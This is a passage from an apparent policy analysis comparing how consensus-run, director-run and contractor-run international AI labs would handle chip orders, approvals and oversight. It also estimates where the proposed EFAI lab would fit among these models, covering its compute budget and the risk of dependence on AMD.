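The chip order accounts for 73 per cent of the waiting in the consensus lab and 85 per cent in the director's lab. If the engineers asked for the chips on 1 January, the director's lab would sign a contract just before the end of the year, but the consensus lab would still not have signed one. At the current pace, a leading developer would release five or six models before the consensus lab signed. In the contractor's lab, the release takes longest, at four of the nine weeks.

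Several waits can overlap, so the totals are not a forecast of how late each lab would finish. For example, researchers can keep working on their existing chips while a tender is under way. The chip figures are the least certain, because the LUMI-AI purchase was for a whole new machine and a repeat order should be simpler.

If the members had approved an option to buy more chips in the original contracts, the purchase might take three weeks. The totals would then fall to 30 weeks for the consensus lab and 12 for the director's lab, while the contractor's lab would stay at nine. A publicly run lab could decide almost as fast as a contractor if its founders wrote good purchasing rules. The consensus lab would still be much slower, and its longest wait would be for the new research plan.

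If better methods bring a sixfold gain each year, the rate used earlier, a lab that adopts a typical improvement three months late also needs almost 1.6 times as much computing in the meantime. A real lab would want to change its plan many times a year, but a council that meets twice a year offers only two regular chances to do so.

The failed run matters more than it appears to in the table, because leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for three weeks would cost about 100 million dollars at the rental price used earlier. A whole run of 10²⁶ operations would cost only 140 million. The consensus lab could avoid most of this loss by using the GPUs for small experiments while it waited, if the centre's owner allowed it.

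The table also assumes that members approve everything at the first attempt. If seven governments have a 70 per cent chance of agreeing unanimously, as calculated earlier, repeating the procedure after each refusal would raise the consensus lab's average wait for a release from about eight weeks to 11. The longer wait may be justified for a dangerous model, but it is much harder to justify for a chip order.

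### Speed and dominance

The contractor's lab depends on one powerful government and one powerful company. The company's freedom to buy chips saves far more time than the American majority does. If all nine founders had to approve the larger chip order, their replies would take about eight and a half weeks instead of three, and the year's total would rise from nine weeks to between 14 and 15. This would still be less than a quarter of the total for the director's lab.

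The American majority may not be necessary for speed. If the nine founders had equal votes and any six could approve the order, the sixth reply would arrive after three weeks on average, the same time it takes to hear from the United States alone. The best argument for the 52 per cent majority is therefore political. The United States might not join a project in which others could outvote it, and the project would struggle without American chips and companies.

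The company's power is harder to check. It would choose the methods, employ the researchers and be the first to know about a security incident, which it might have commercial reasons to play down. The treaty could require it to report incidents to the founders within hours and let government inspectors work at the site. The founders could also threaten to replace the company, but a new tender might take nine months, more than four times as long as all the decisions in the table together. Having a second company work on part of the programme would make the threat more believable, but it would also divide the chips and let more people see the secrets.

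EFAI could face a milder version of this problem. AMD, one of its founding partners, will also supply the chips for LUMI-AI. If the lab's computing time came mainly from machines like LUMI-AI, its researchers would have a practical reason to write their software for AMD's chips, even if a competitor's later became better. The statutes could keep AMD's representatives out of decisions about hardware.

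### EFAI's likely place among the three

EFAI's promised computing time resembles the consensus lab's, because each state would presumably contribute hours on machines it controls or shares. A director who wanted more chips, or the same chips at a different centre, would have to ask the owner. The private money could make EFAI more like the director's lab if it arrives as cash and the director is allowed to spend it freely.

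The 800 million euros come to 160 million a year. A quarter of that would pay for about 23 million GPU-hours, or some 2,600 GPUs running all year. The rest would have to cover salaries and everything else. That is far too few GPUs to train a leading model quickly, but researchers could test a new method on them within days while the assembly considered a larger change.
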